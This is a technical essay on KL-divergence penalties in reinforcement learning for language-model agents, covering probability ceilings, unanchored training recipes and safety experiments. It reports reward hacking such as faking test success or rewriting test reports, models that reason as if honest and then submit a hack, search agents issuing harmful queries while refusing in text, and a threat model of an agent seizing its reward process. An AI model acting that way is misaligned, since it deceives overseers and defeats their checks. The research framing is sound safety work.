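| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 or more | 100% |

The event can be anything that follows from the rollout by a fixed rule, such as a deletion inside a program, a purchase by a frozen subagent, or a customer's complaint a week later. A quantilizer's cap also applies to these events, so none becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

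These figures are ceilings. A policy reaches one only if all of its divergence comes from changing the probability of that event, with the relative probabilities of outcomes within the event, and of those outside it, the same as in the reference. In ordinary training, most of the divergence comes from other changes, such as a different style of reasoning or better search queries. A ceiling of 41% is therefore not a forecast of the event's probability, only the highest value that the divergence alone allows.

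Safety papers sometimes use a looser limit, Pinsker's inequality, under which an event's probability can differ between the two models by at most √(D/2). *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds the probability of a harmful response this way. At 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a rise of 22 percentage points, while the formula above allows 1.2 points for the one-in-a-million event. At 2 nats or more, √(D/2) is at least 1, so the inequality no longer limits the probability.

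### Long runs and large totals

A small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a long task. If the reference is evenly split between two words and the policy prefers one of them 57% of the time, the divergence is about 0.01 nats. At 0.01 nats per token, the total reaches 200 nats over 20,000 tokens of the policy's own text, which is not unusual for a long coding task. A divergence of 200 nats is enough for the policy to make an event certain even if the event's probability under the reference is one in 10⁸⁶.

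At this rate, the ceiling for the one-in-a-million event reaches 100% after about 1,400 tokens. It was already 100% for the short search run in the earlier example, which totaled 15 nats. To stay within 5 nats, a 20,000-token run would have to average at most 0.00025 nats per token. To stay within 0.1 nats, it would have to average at most 0.000005.

The guarantee still holds when tool outputs are masked from the loss, but it fails over a run this long. The masking doesn't contribute to that failure, because the policy generated all 20,000 tokens itself.

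A total of 200 nats doesn't show where the policy changed, so it may still be harmless. Suppose that at one point the agent can either list some files or delete them, and training raises the probability of deletion from 0.1% to 50%. This adds about 2.8 nats at a single token. Averaged over the run, that is 0.00014 nats per token, which would be too small to notice among thousands of small changes in phrasing when the overall average is 0.01.

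*Don't Peek at the Answer* gives some reason to expect changes to concentrate like this. It argues that when the reward depends only on the final answer, a token-by-token penalty favours changing the few tokens of the answer over changing the reasoning, because each changed token adds to the penalty. The argument is about math answers, but an agent's tool call is similar because a few tokens have most of the effect.

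In a related measurement, Su and colleagues compared the same agent's probabilities with and without a short written hint, on tasks that the agent could solve only with the hint. In 78% of successful runs, exactly one turn accounted for at least a fifth of the total log ratio, and no run had more than three such turns. Two versions of an agent can therefore behave almost identically for most of a run and differ at one decisive step. Both versions here used the same weights, so the comparison doesn't show what training does.

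*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed total divergence budget to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted books. It pairs a capable model with a safer one trained only on openly licensed text, and allows the combined output to diverge from the safer model by at most K nats. Each token gets an allowance of K divided by the maximum length, and any unused part carries over to later tokens. Unlike a penalty, this sets a fixed limit on divergence, which holds for every prompt and at any length up to the maximum.

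### A price on the total or a price per token

How strongly a penalty restrains the total depends on whether the software adds or averages the log ratios. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which uses a teacher model as its anchor, gives the case for averaging. A sum grows with the length of the output, so a summed penalty can push the model towards short answers, and the right β for one dataset may be wrong for another. Averaging divides the sum by the number of tokens, so the penalty no longer grows just because the output is longer.

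It also removes the link to the total, which is the quantity the ceiling depends on. With β = 0.001, the two runs above compare like this:

| Run | Policy's tokens | Total divergence (nats) | Penalty if summed | Penalty if averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search question | 300 | 15 | 0.015 | 0.00005 |
| Long coding task | 20,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.00001 |

The long run has thirteen times the divergence of the short one, but with averaging its penalty is a fifth of the short run's. Each additional nat in the long run lowers the score by 0.001 under the sum and by 0.00000005 under the average. With averaging, β penalizes the rate of divergence rather than the total, and an agent can keep a low rate indefinitely.

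This happens when the software averages the divergence but not the reward. The GRPO formula used by Jin and colleagues divides both the policy loss and the KL term by the same number of tokens, so the balance between reward and divergence within one rollout is the same as with sums. However, the weight of one rollout against another changes, since each token of the long run counts about a sixty-seventh as much as a token of the short run. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) draws the same distinction between dividing every rollout by one shared constant, which changes nothing, and dividing each by its own length, which changes the objective. A published equation may not show which of these the code does. For example, the one in Su and colleagues' paper averages the policy loss over tokens and writes the divergence as a single symbol outside the average.

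When the penalty is in the loss, each token's update depends only on that token's own divergence, so even a correctly summed penalty doesn't act directly on the total divergence. Tang and Munos call the resulting gradient partial at best. They found that with k, it isn't even a partial gradient of any divergence between whole sequences, because k swaps the two models while the contexts still come from the policy.

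For these reasons, β is a poor guide to the ceiling. To find the ceiling, a developer has to measure D by summing the plain log ratios over each rollout and averaging the sums. The probabilities should be the ones used to sample the text. Zhang points out that the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities even with identical weights, because of rounding and sampling settings.

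### What the derivation assumes

The result holds only if the environment responds by the same rule under both models and the harm is rare when the reference model acts in that environment. Even then, the limit applies only to the average over the tasks used to measure the divergence.

The condition on the environment fails more easily than it seems. Suppose the shop's agent keeps a file of notes that later runs read. After a month of work, the policy will have left different notes from those the reference would have left, so the file no longer gives the same response under both models. Treating the whole month as a single rollout restores the cancellation, but then the divergences add up. Fifty runs at 0.1 nats each come to 5 nats, which moves the ceiling for a one-in-a-million event from 1.2% to 41%. (A subagent that changes during training breaks the condition in another way.)

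The ceiling still holds when a tool is random, such as a search engine that returns different pages on different days, because the tool's probabilities still cancel. But randomness can invalidate the formula for the best policy under a penalty, which multiplies the reference by exp(r/β). In Zhang's counterexample, an agent has only one possible action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. Every policy therefore has zero divergence and an average reward of one half. Applied to whole rollouts with β = 0.5, the formula would make success 88% likely, which no policy can achieve because the agent doesn't control the coin.

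Xiong and colleagues derive the correct solution by working backwards from the last action. At each step, the solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of an action averaged over the tool's possible responses. The two solutions agree if what came before fully determines the tool's output, as when a program does arithmetic.

Leaving out tool outputs can weaken the guarantee when the same tool call can return different responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes any single answer at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, but this cap can fail for whole runs. Suppose an agent takes an unusual first step because it usually leads to success, gets an unlucky response, and takes a second unusual step to recover. By Xiong and colleagues' equations, each step can become almost exp(1/β) times as likely,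 so the pair can become almost exp(2/β) times as likely. At β = 0.5, exp(2/β) is about 55, while the cap for a single answer is about 7.4.

*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) puts separate weights on the policy's divergence and the divergence of the environment's transitions. The changed transitions are used only for planning, since the agent can't alter how the real environment responds. The sign of the second weight determines whether the agent plans for better or worse luck than it should expect. Setting the two weights equal gives the familiar penalty on whole trajectories, and the resulting plan is risk-seeking. As in the coin example, it wrongly treats luck as something the agent can choose.

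The pessimistic setting is more interesting for safety. Suppose a tool fails 1% of the time and each failure causes a loss of 1. An ordinary planner would use the expected loss, 0.01. In Bhole and colleagues' formula, with the environment's parameter at −5, the equivalent loss is 0.18, so the agent would avoid the tool unless its benefit exceeded that. This penalty makes the agent cautious about its tools, which a penalty on the policy's tokens doesn't do.

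The ceiling also depends heavily on b, the reference's own rate of harm. If the reference, given write access to the shop's accounts, would delete valid payments in 2% of runs, then 0.1 nats allows the policy to do so in up to 11%. A model that is harmless in conversation may well have a rate like that the first time it handles a database. A thousand test runs without a deletion show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If the rate were 0.3%, 0.1 nats would allow deletions in up to about 5% of runs. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take roughly three million clean runs.

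Finally, D is an average over tasks, so it can be small even when the policy diverges sharply on a few of them. Suppose the policy matches the reference exactly on 99% of training tasks and diverges by 10 nats on the 1% that involve deleting files. The average is 0.1 nats. The ceiling of 1.2% still holds over all tasks, but the ceiling on the file-deletion tasks is 76%.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that, when a model is fine-tuned on example answers, a limit on average degradation can hold while a fraction of the safety prompts gets much worse. They propose limiting that fraction directly. In their main experiments, no more than 5% of safety examples may lose over 0.1 nats of log-probability on the safe answer, compared with the reference. A developer could set a similar limit on the divergence of individual rollouts. It would still cover only the kinds of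 task in the training set, so if none of them gave the agent write access to a database, the measured D would not measure how the agent uses that access.

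## How well does the penalty restrain a model where it does apply?

At the strengths developers normally use, a divergence penalty slows reward hacking but seldom stops it. Models trained by reinforcement learning tend to keep their old skills and stay fairly close to where they started even without a penalty. Most of this evidence comes from chat models and self-contained problems. In the most detailed study of a tool-using agent, training with the penalty still made the agent's searches more harmful. The role of the reference policy also gives a theoretical reason to expect the penalty to restrain models poorly.

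### A reference that only imitates

Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty can fail badly when the reference only imitates a person whom the developers trust. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because its data don't rule the action out. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but takes the action 1% of the time, so its divergence from the person is infinite.

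Their main theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy can exploit this gap while incurring only a small penalty. It assumes an ideal imitator, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every possible computer program. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and predicting the person's past actions badly also lowers it. The theorem also involves an event that has never happened before.

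For any program that predicts the person well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs, and then predicts that the person will do whatever earns close to the maximum reward. Both programs fit the person's record equally well, because the event isn't in the record. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^−Δ of the shorter one's weight.

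A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of its run. Δ is the combined length of the shortest descriptions of the reward function, the event and the amount of reward to aim for, plus a constant. If Δ were 100 bits, the divergence would be at most about 69 nats, compared with 200 for the 20,000-token coding run in the earlier example.

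The bound doesn't depend on how the person behaved or how long the imitator watched. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this progress is slower than any computable function that grows without limit.

The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which the paper takes as a premise. Its example is an agent that could get the most reward by seizing control of the process that sets the reward. The ideal imitator is far from any real language model, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. But a careful predictor shouldn't rule much out in an unfamiliar situation, and that part of the argument probably applies to real models too. This weakness may affect agents more than chat models, since any tool can return something unlike the reference model's training data.

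### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that is weak by current standards. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation without tools, and a copy of Mixtral with no further training played the student. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The reference model was also Mixtral.

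They first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed β and couldn't find a value that worked. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When β was high enough to prevent this, the teacher never learned anything. They then switched to a hard limit on the divergence, of either 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, which count as neutral and score 0.5. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Nearly all the divergence came in the first few turns. After several silent exchanges, the reference model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably.

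Under a 10-nat limit, a policy can always do something the reference does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student's remarks with silence, as the policy did. If they are right, the policy was further from human teachers than from the model imitating them. When comparing pairs of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

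Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the chance of deleting a file at 2%, 0.5% and zero, the reference uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the set includes an accurate model of the person, any policy is at least as far from this reference as from the person, so limiting its divergence from the reference also limits its divergence from the person.

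One drawback is that the agent sometimes stops to ask, although these requests become rare over time. Keeping an agent's behaviour human-like may also limit its performance. The larger problem is that nobody has a practical way to compute such a reference for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate one, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

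### How strong would β have to be?

The formula for the best policy under a penalty explains why a fixed β is so hard to set. Consider a task on which honest attempts always fail and earn 0, while a certain hack earns 1. The optimal policy multiplies the hack's original probability by exp(1/β) before rescaling. The table shows how often it would then use the hack:

| β | Reference hacks once in 100 tries | Once in a million | Once in a billion |
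|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.003% | 0.000003% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 33% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The penalty's effect depends sharply on its coefficient, β. If the reference model would produce a hack one time in a million, the penalty prevents it almost completely at β = 0.1 but hardly at all at β = 0.05. The search agents described earlier used β = 0.001. The results for 0.1 and 0.05 assume a summed penalty, and an averaged one is even weaker.

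The most informative experiment comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The test software had three deliberate weaknesses. A program could make every comparison come out equal, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report. The prompt described these hacks and told the model not to use them.

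All four models learned to hack for most of the β values tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). In further runs on a 32-billion-parameter model, with β as high as 0.1, lower values led to faster and more consistent hacking, so the penalty did restrain the model somewhat.

Golechha and colleagues then tested whether the models that hacked also misbehaved in other settings, such as by disrupting a monitoring system or framing a colleague. In their list of the most misaligned runs, the 7-billion-parameter model averages a misalignment score of 4.0% with no penalty (β = 0) and 4.3% at β = 0.02. Across the experiments, they report more misalignment without the penalty, but the rates vary considerably between runs.

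The penalty also seemed to change how the models reasoned. Without it (β = 0), they tended to mention the hack in their written reasoning. With β at 0.02, they more often reasoned as though they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted the hack, even though the prompt had asked for faithful reasoning. Golechha and colleagues base this observation on only two comparisons and don't claim to have established the cause.

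If the effect is real, it fits the earlier argument that a token-by-token penalty favours changing the final answer over changing the reasoning. The reference model's reasoning on a programming problem looks like an honest attempt, so the penalty would tend to preserve that appearance even when the program is a hack. That would make misbehaviour harder to catch by reading the reasoning.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left the KL penalty out of their chat experiment by default because they had not seen it improve performance. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they trained small models on scores from one judge model and then graded them with a stronger one. With training judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the training score rose while the stronger judge's score fell, the usual sign of reward hacking.

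A strong penalty can also preserve bad behavior. In the earlier example with five possible answers, suppose the third "right" answer, which has a probability of 0.18 under the reference, is a hack that the verifier accepts. The accepted answers keep the same relative proportions at every β, so hacks always make up 36% of them. The policy hacks 18% of the time before training, 26% at β = 1 and 36% at β = 0.1.

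*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports an experiment in which keeping the model close to the base model was a drawback. With a weak penalty, training brought the share of hacks among accepted answers about 10 percentage points below the base model's share. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 undid that improvement and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%. According to the paper, the penalty helps only when the base model's mix of honest and hacked answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. That can easily be the case, as in another of the paper's experiments, where the hacking rate rose from 5% to 100% and a policy held to the base model's mix would have done far better.

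The penalty seems useful when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it fixed, and that periodically replacing the reference with the current policy worked better still. It credits the penalty with keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, which is the first of the two safety arguments for the penalty. However, each replacement discards the old reference, so after several replacements the policy may be far from the model that the developers originally trusted.

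### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can preserve a model's existing skills even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, with reinforcement learning that used no KL penalty and rewarded only success or failure. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Both methods could reach high accuracy on the new task, but fine-tuning weakened unrelated skills, such as general knowledge and programming, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

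Forgetting closely followed the divergence, measured only on the new task, between the original and the trained model. The most often quoted R² is 0.96, meaning that divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, but it comes from a small network that classified images of digits and clothing. For the language models, R² was 0.71, which is still strong. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 in the digit experiment.

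The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over what the original model would write. A penalty in the loss usually reduces this divergence because of the penalty's gradient. The safety argument depends on the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), because it concerns new behaviour rather than lost behaviour. In the digit experiment, the two directions predicted forgetting about equally well, at 0.96 and 0.93.

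Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the closeness to the policy learning from its own samples. Training can reinforce only answers the policy already gives, so it tends to adjust how often the policy gives them. They checked this by training only on the policy's own correct answers, which gave much the same result as ordinary reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on suitable examples can also keep the policy close to the original. In the digit experiment, they calculated the set of correct labels nearest to the original network's behaviour, and fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

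They also prove that, under idealised conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, this kind of training converges to the always-right policy closest to the starting policy. In the five-answer example, that policy is the reference with its wrong answers filtered out. At β = 0 the objective gives every always-right policy the same score, so the convergence to the closest one must come from the training process.

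Lambert describes a training run of about a million episodes in which β, the penalty's weight, stayed at 0. Divergence from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated, while reward kept climbing. He also cites a navigation study in which the researchers changed the format of the directions after training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new format from 81% to 92%, while fine-tuning reduced it to 1%.

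These results are encouraging about a model's skills, but they are weaker evidence about its conduct. The theorem concerns the closest policy that always earns the reward, and if only a hack earns the reward, that policy hacks. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that nobody knows whether the relationship between divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models.

### A search agent with the penalty on

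Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, studied how learning to use a search engine changes a model's conduct. They started with Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model of 3 billion, all of which already refused harmful requests. The training questions were ordinary trivia. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right, with some credit for using the required format and for finding a page that contained the answer. They trained with both PPO and GRPO and set the KL coefficient to 0.001. The mask excluded retrieved text, but the penalty still applied to every search query the models wrote.

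They then gave the models harmful requests, such as asking how to launder money. A separate model scored how firmly each model refused, how harmless its whole answer was, and how harmless each search query was. Scores ranged from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour. In some tests, a trigger made the model start with a search before it could refuse. One trigger was an instruction to begin with the words "I need to search for more information."

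The scores below are for searches of a local copy of Wikipedia. The last row for each model averages the four triggers that don't include a refusal of their own:

| Model | Refusal | Answer safety | Search safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B before training | 91.8 | 92.5 | – |
| Qwen 7B after training | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B before training, with trigger | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 7B after training, with trigger | 74.9 | 70.5 | 29.9 |
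| Llama 3B before training | 96.2 | 96.9 | – |
| Llama 3B after training | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3B before training, with trigger | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B after training, with trigger | 80.4 | 78.3 | 16.7 |

The trained models refused as firmly as before when there was no trigger, which fits the finding that reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour. With a trigger, their searches were more harmful than those of the original models, and they followed one harmful query with several more specific ones until they found an answer.

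The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 68.6% in search safety for Qwen compared with the original model. But the figure seems to compare the trained model with and without a trigger, because it matches that model's fall from 72.3 without one to 22.7 with the most effective one. The trigger also makes the original model much worse, so training seems to account for about 6 or 7 points in this table. That is probably a low estimate, because the table's trained scores come from PPO, and Yang and colleagues found larger drops with GRPO. They trained each configuration only once, though the effect went in the same direction in all of them.

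The larger models could refuse requests in their text while sending harmful queries to the search engine. For example, after training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal without any trigger, but only 22.8 for search safety.

Yang and colleagues didn't measure the effect of varying β, so the study can't show how much worse the models would have been without a penalty. The models still got worse under a penalty of ordinary strength that applied directly to the query tokens. The training questions were all harmless, so the penalty never compared the trained model with the reference model on a harmful request.

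One experiment offers weak evidence about a stronger KL penalty. Yang and colleagues restored the original level of search safety by penalising an internal pattern associated with harmful queries. Those runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times the earlier value. A control run that penalised a random pattern restored none of the lost safety. If the control used the same coefficient, the stronger KL penalty made no visible difference by itself.

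### Sentences or plans?

Researchers have two conflicting intuitions about how a penalty on token probabilities affects a model's plans. The optimistic intuition is that the penalty should make bizarre plans rare, because they consist of unusual actions. If training changes the probabilities of actions only slightly, and reinforces only what has already worked, the model should rarely arrive at a strange plan that looks good only in theory. The pessimistic intuition is that the penalty mostly keeps the sentences natural, and a model can write pages of sensible English that end in a decision to cheat.

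The earlier ceiling on events also applies to plans, but most of a plan's divergence arises at the point where the policy commits to it. Suppose the online shop's agent writes, "These duplicates are safe to delete," which the reference would write at that point in one run out of a thousand. Always writing it adds 6.9 nats of divergence. The thirty lines of code that follow may add almost none, because the reference, with the same sentence in its context, would write much the same program. At β = 0.001, the whole plan lowers the reward by about 0.007. The silent teacher's penalties followed this pattern.

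Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write strategies for 72 simulated systems of rules, many based on real regulations as they stood before authorities closed a known loophole. Although nobody told it to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61% of the historical ones, in ordinary prose and without breaking the rules as written. Regularising the training slowed the search for loopholes but didn't suppress it. The model didn't carry out any of its strategies, so this too is closer to a chat result than an agent result.

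Training can have a hard time finding a hack in the first place, as the optimistic intuition holds. In one set of experiments, Golechha and colleagues taught the models about the hacks through invented documents and didn't mention the hacks in the prompt. With β at 0, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. If a policy almost never tries a hack, training has almost nothing to reinforce, with or without a penalty. That protection weakens as models get better at finding hacks, and it can vanish quickly once a hack has earned a few rewards.

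The present evidence favors the pessimistic intuition about the penalty, at least when β is 0.02 or less. The experiments that varied β used chat or self-contained problems, and the search-agent study wasn't designed to compare penalties. A direct test would train agents on long tasks at several values of β and count the harmful plans they carry out.

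## Do current agent-training recipes still keep an anchor?

Anchors are becoming rare in published agent-training recipes. The 2026 recipes for GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and TMax all use reinforcement learning with no penalty for diverging from a fixed model. They limit each update instead, which helps keep training stable but lets the policy move any distance over a long run. Some smaller projects still keep the penalty, usually with a low β.

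*GLM-5* (2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026) come from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, and K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At the other end of the scale, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, trained open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to do tasks in a computer's terminal. The table compares these recipes with the search agents described earlier:

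| Recipe | Source | Anchor | Other limits on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Jin and colleagues | Starting model, β = 0.001 | Clipping of the ratio to 0.8–1.2 |
| Search agents tested for safety | Yang and colleagues | Starting model, β = 0.001 | Clipping, as in PPO and GRPO |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | *GLM-5* | None | Clipping to 0.8–1.28, and a mask on tokens where the sampling and training software disagree by more than a factor of 2 |
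| GLM-5, agent stage | *GLM-5* | None | Mask on tokens that have moved too far since sampling, and a limit on the age of rollouts |
| Kimi K2.5 | *Kimi K2.5* | None | Penalty on the squared log ratio to the previous policy, and a mask outside an interval |
| Kimi K3 | Lambert | None | Mask outside a log-ratio interval |
| TMax | Ivison and colleagues | None, β = 0 | Mask on tokens whose probability has changed by more than 0.1 |

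Other agent papers from 2026, including *Look Back to Move Forward* and *MRC-MMAgent*, still use a KL term. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish very little about their training losses, so outsiders can't tell whether the most widely used agents are trained with an anchor.

### Four recipes without an anchor

Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 in three stages of reinforcement learning, covering reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. For the reasoning stage, in which the model solved problems in mathematics, science and programming, the company says it removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". The loss for that stage contains a β, set to 2, but this β only limits how far a token's probability may differ between the sampling and training software and isn't the weight of a KL penalty.

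The agent stage, in which the model repaired software, worked in a terminal and searched the web, has a loss of its own. The quantity to maximise is

J = E[ f(ρ_t) · A_t · log π(a_t | h_t) ]

Here ρ_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and A_t is the advantage. The function f equals ρ_t inside an interval around 1 and zero outside it, so a token whose probability has changed too much since sampling drops out of the update. This loss has no KL term either. Zhipu AI also discards any rollout that began too many policy versions ago and, as is usual, leaves environment tokens out of the loss.

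*GLM-5* gives no separate loss for the general stage. Zhipu AI calls the human-written answers in that stage "stylistic and qualitative anchors", but these are examples of good writing, not a reference policy.

Moonshot's loss for Kimi K2.5 looks more like a divergence penalty:

J = (1/N) · Σ [ clip(ρ_t) · A − τ · (log ρ_t)² ]

In this formula, ρ_t compares the current policy with the previous one, A is the rollout's reward minus the average for the same problem, and τ is a weight whose value Moonshot doesn't give. The squared term grows when a token's probability moves in either direction. A mask also removes the policy gradient for any token whose log ratio leaves a set interval. Moonshot found this mask essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

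Setting the slope of this loss to zero shows that, for small changes, each update moves log ρ_t toward roughly A/(2τ). If τ were 5, a rollout that scored 0.5 above average would raise the log-probability of each of its tokens by about 0.05. The loss for the next update then measures changes from these new log-probabilities.

For Kimi K3, Lambert reports that Moonshot again used no KL penalty and no reference policy, and that a log-ratio interval limits the updates.

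Ivison and colleagues built TMax on open-instruct, a training library with a default β of 0.05, but they set β to 0. They limit how far the model moves with DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), a method from early 2026 that compares a token's probability at sampling with the probability the training software now gives it. TMax drops a token from the update if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1.

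An ordinary clip uses the ratio of the two probabilities. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the ratio is 3, far outside a typical clip range, but the difference is only 0.0002. According to Lambert, a single token's ratio is a noisy estimate of how far the policy has moved, and it can become extreme when the token is rare. That noise doesn't trigger a threshold on the difference.

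This makes sense for stability but doesn't help with safety. The earlier jump from once in a billion times to once in a hundred changes an act's probability by only 0.01, so DPPO with TMax's threshold would allow the whole jump in a single update.

### Why a trust region is not an anchor

The four unanchored recipes limit the policy only by comparing it with a recent version of itself. When that version changes, later comparisons use the new one.

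If a token's log-probability rises by 0.05 in one update, the probability ratio is about 1.05, which is within every numerical limit in the table. Over 500 updates, the standard length of a TMax run, such rises can total 25 nats without any single update exceeding those limits. That total multiplies the token's probability by about 72 billion.

A squared penalty like Kimi K2.5's would add 0.05²τ = 0.0025τ for each of those updates, or 1.25τ over the whole run. If the same penalty measured the distance from the starting model, it would be 625τ by the end.

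Few single tokens can gain 25 nats of log-probability, because a probability can't exceed 1, but a whole plan easily can. If each token in a fifty-token plan gains 0.05 nats per update, the plan gains 2.5 nats per update and 25 nats after ten. Even an ordinary plan has room for this gain. If its fifty tokens have a typical probability of 0.61 each, the model would write that exact plan about once in 72 billion attempts.

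A mask also constrains the model less than a penalty does within a single update. It removes a token from the update once that token's probability has moved too far, but it doesn't move the probability back. An anchor keeps pulling the model towards the starting model throughout training.

Policies may stay close to their starting point even without a penalty. *RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning tends to have this effect, and in Lambert's run with β at 0 the divergence levelled off. TMax's 9-billion-parameter model also improved on tasks outside its training set. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 46% to 55%. These results are reassuring about ordinary skills, but the loss doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point, so a developer who wants to rely on that closeness has to measure it.

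### Why developers dropped the penalty

One reason is that the mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the program that trains on them has replaced drift from the starting model as the most urgent problem in training agents. Long agent tasks make this mismatch worse. To avoid leaving expensive chips idle, developers run generation and training at the same time, so one rollout can contain text from several versions of the policy. Updates based on the wrong probabilities can accumulate until the reward collapses.

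Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after about 300 updates. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision reduced the mismatch for the Qwen 3.5 models, and sampling more rollouts per task also helped. They were surprised that more reliable sandboxes, the isolated environments where the agent's commands run, helped too. With better sandboxes, a run that would have collapsed at 300 updates could train smoothly to 1,000. Lambert adds that the instability increased when rollouts exceeded ten model turns and didn't appear below five.

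Penalizing divergence from the starting model doesn't correct this mismatch. At the first update, the policy and the reference are the same model, so their divergence is zero. But the two programs may already assign different probabilities to the same tokens. This is why developers now focus on masks that compare the policy with the sampler.

The penalty may still have some indirect value. Lambert, who also helped develop TMax, says that a small KL term made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team settled on β = 0. The lecture gives no figures for either effect and discusses the trade-off only in terms of stability and reward. A developer who chooses β on those two measures wouldn't notice any safety benefit.

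Zhipu AI omits the penalty to speed up training. A penalty offsets part of the reward for every useful change, so the policy learns more slowly and may stop short of the highest reward. It also adds computing time, because a second copy of the model, the reference, has to score every rollout.

Another reason Lambert gives is that a verifier is much harder to exploit than a reward model. If the penalty's purpose is to keep the policy where a reward model is accurate, a reliable verifier makes the penalty less necessary. This argument is good when the reward checks the answer to a math problem, but weaker for agent tasks, where the verifier is often a short test program written by a person or a model.

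For TMax, Ivison and colleagues generated 14,601 terminal tasks with one language model and had another, GPT-5.6 Sol, look for flaws. It judged that 76% of the tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, another 11% gave the answer away, and only 8% had no problem. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol repair what it could and dropped the remaining flawed tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of terminal skills, after training on the repaired set, compared with 59.8% after training on the unrepaired set. Ivison and colleagues think the model improved because it had fewer shortcuts to rely on. The repaired tasks weren't graded again, so some of the weak tests may remain.

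Much of what an agent learns has no verifier, so Zhipu AI and Moonshot both use reward models for open-ended tasks. Zhipu AI warns that reward models that give the outcome a single score are especially easy to exploit, so it combines several kinds of reward. Moonshot scores answers against several alternative sets of criteria for the same reason. These measures may protect against reward exploitation better than a divergence penalty does, but they don't keep the policy close to a trusted model.

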